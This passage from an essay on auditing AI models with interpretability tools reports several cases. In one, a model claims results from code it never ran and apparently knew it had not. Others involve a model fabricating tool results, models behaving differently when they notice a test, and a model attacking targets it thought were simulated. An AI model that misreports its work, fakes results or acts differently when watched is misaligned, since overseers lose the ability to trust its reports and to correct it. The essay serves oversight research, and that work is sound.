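In another example, the model wrote that a new version of a game-playing program "wins decisively" in its runs. The model could not run code, so the claim was false. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model knew it had never run the program.

The card's section on model internals reports no check of these findings with a probe, an SAE or an intervention. The evidence is repetition across positions, the rating and human review. That is a reasonable standard for deciding what to investigate, but it falls short of the confirmation Anthropic recommended in May. Monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model, so they don't show how common the patterns are in the released version.

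The card doesn't rely much on them. Anthropic judged that the patterns matched those in earlier models and didn't indicate significant misalignment. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it did so because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioral evidence.

The Claude Mythos 5.2 card, published later in the fall, sets a more demanding standard. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 using readouts from interpretability tools. A score of 6 or higher requires the readouts to connect an internal state to a concrete choice. For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

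cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behavior, either in direction or in size. This is a serious gap. A judge who reads that the model noticed a test and then sees it refuse a request may connect the two, even if the model would have refused anyway. Running the same scenarios with the awareness suppressed by steering would help to measure the difference, as long as the steering didn't disrupt anything else.

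Without such a measurement, an auditor shouldn't discount bad behavior because of a readout. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A finding that the model thought its victims were simulated may help explain an attack, but it doesn't show that the model would spare real ones.

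### A procedure for auditors

An auditor can weigh conflicting findings using the steps below, illustrated with the made-up game results. In that case, one tool indicated that the model knew it had run nothing, and another detected no sign of this.

1. **Pin down the claim.** That the model ran nothing is a claim about the transcript, and anyone can check it. That the model knew this is a claim about its activations. That the knowledge affected what it wrote is a claim about behavior. The auditor should state which claim is in dispute and what result would count against it, and make sure that both tools read the relevant layers and tokens.

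2. **Measure each tool's error rates on matched controls.** Bazzani and Mossing created suitable positive cases by giving Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and keeping the runs in which it silently made up a result. The matching negative cases would be the same tasks with a working tool and a true result in similar words. The number of controls limits what the auditor can conclude. If a tool raises no false alarms on 50 negative cases, its true false positive rate could still be almost 6%. With a detection rate of 50%, that would mean a likelihood ratio of about 9, far below the 50 in the invented example.

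3. **Look for an independent or causal test.** The best test is one for which the competing explanations predict different results. Sometimes the auditor can skip the internals altogether. To find out whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, Bazzani and Mossing removed the hint and checked whether the answer changed. For the game results, the auditor could suppress the internal state that supposedly represents the fabrication and see whether the model still writes the same claim. Suppressing random directions of the same size would provide a comparison. If no such test is possible, the auditor can combine the measured ratios, but should count tools that share activations, training data or a judge as less than separate witnesses.

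4. **Report what remains unresolved.** The auditor should give the range of probabilities that the measured error rates allow, name the tool that disagreed and say how often it detects this kind of state. If nobody has measured that, the report should say so instead of treating the tool's silence as reassurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does something similar on a larger scale. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.
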